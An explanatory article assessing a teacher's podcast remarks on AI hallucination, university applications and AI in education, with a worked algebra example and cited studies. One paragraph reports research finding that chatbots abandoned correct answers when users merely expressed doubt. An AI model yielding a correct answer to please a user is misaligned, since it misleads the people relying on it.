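Li discussed these limits as a guest on episode 51 of 赛博对话, which appeared on 23 June 2026. The guest is almost certainly the physics teacher, because the programme calls him a popular-science writer and links to the account 李永乐老师, where the teacher publishes his lessons. In a clip from 26 June, he also complains about marking homework and supervising exams, which are common tasks for schoolteachers. The programme published short summaries of his remarks, so the exact wording may not be his.

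According to the summary of the clip on hallucination, Li warns that AI makes things up and advises students to test its answers by logic and keep asking questions until it reaches a sound conclusion. This is good advice for a physics or mathematics problem. If a chatbot gives *x* = 3.5 as the solution to 2(*x* + 3) = 10, a student can substitute 3.5 for *x*, get 13 instead of 10, and reject the answer.

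Logic is much less useful for checking isolated facts, because a wrong birthday is as consistent as the right one. A student needs an independent source for those. Persistent questioning can also introduce errors. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that chatbots of the time often abandoned a correct answer when the user merely expressed doubt.

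The same distinction matters for the episode's main topic, how 12.9 million school-leavers should choose universities and degree courses. Li thinks mature AI tools, built on years of admissions data and the experience of professional advisers, can give applicants personal recommendations and make up for their lack of inside information. He also warns applicants against chasing fashionable subjects and expects AI to threaten mid-level jobs most. Last year's admission score for a particular course is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, so applicants should check it against the official figures even if the rest of the advice makes sense.

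According to 赛博对话's summary, AI developed much faster than Li expected, from a robot that could only chat to a productive tool that picks stocks, reads research literature and advises applicants. His general point is right, and the Unique Games proof four months later went far beyond his examples. Stock-picking is his weakest example, because a program can recommend shares without beating the market.

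He also believes that AI's benefits for education outweigh its harms, because students can get help at any time and teachers can hand over repetitive work. He particularly values AI's ability to find out why a student made a mistake, which he thinks traditional question banks can't do. In the equation above, for example, a student who multiplies only the *x* by 2 and forgets the 3 gets 3.5. A question bank might just mark this wrong and set another equation, while a language model can point out the likely slip. The model's diagnosis can be a hallucination, so a teacher should still check the student's working.

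The summary gives Li's reasons for the benefits but doesn't mention how he weighed the harms. Bastani and colleagues measured one harm in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Li's conclusion is therefore plausible for AI that makes students do the thinking, but too optimistic for a chatbot that does their homework. He also suggests that future exams could let students use AI on real problems, which would test a different skill from the Turkish exam.
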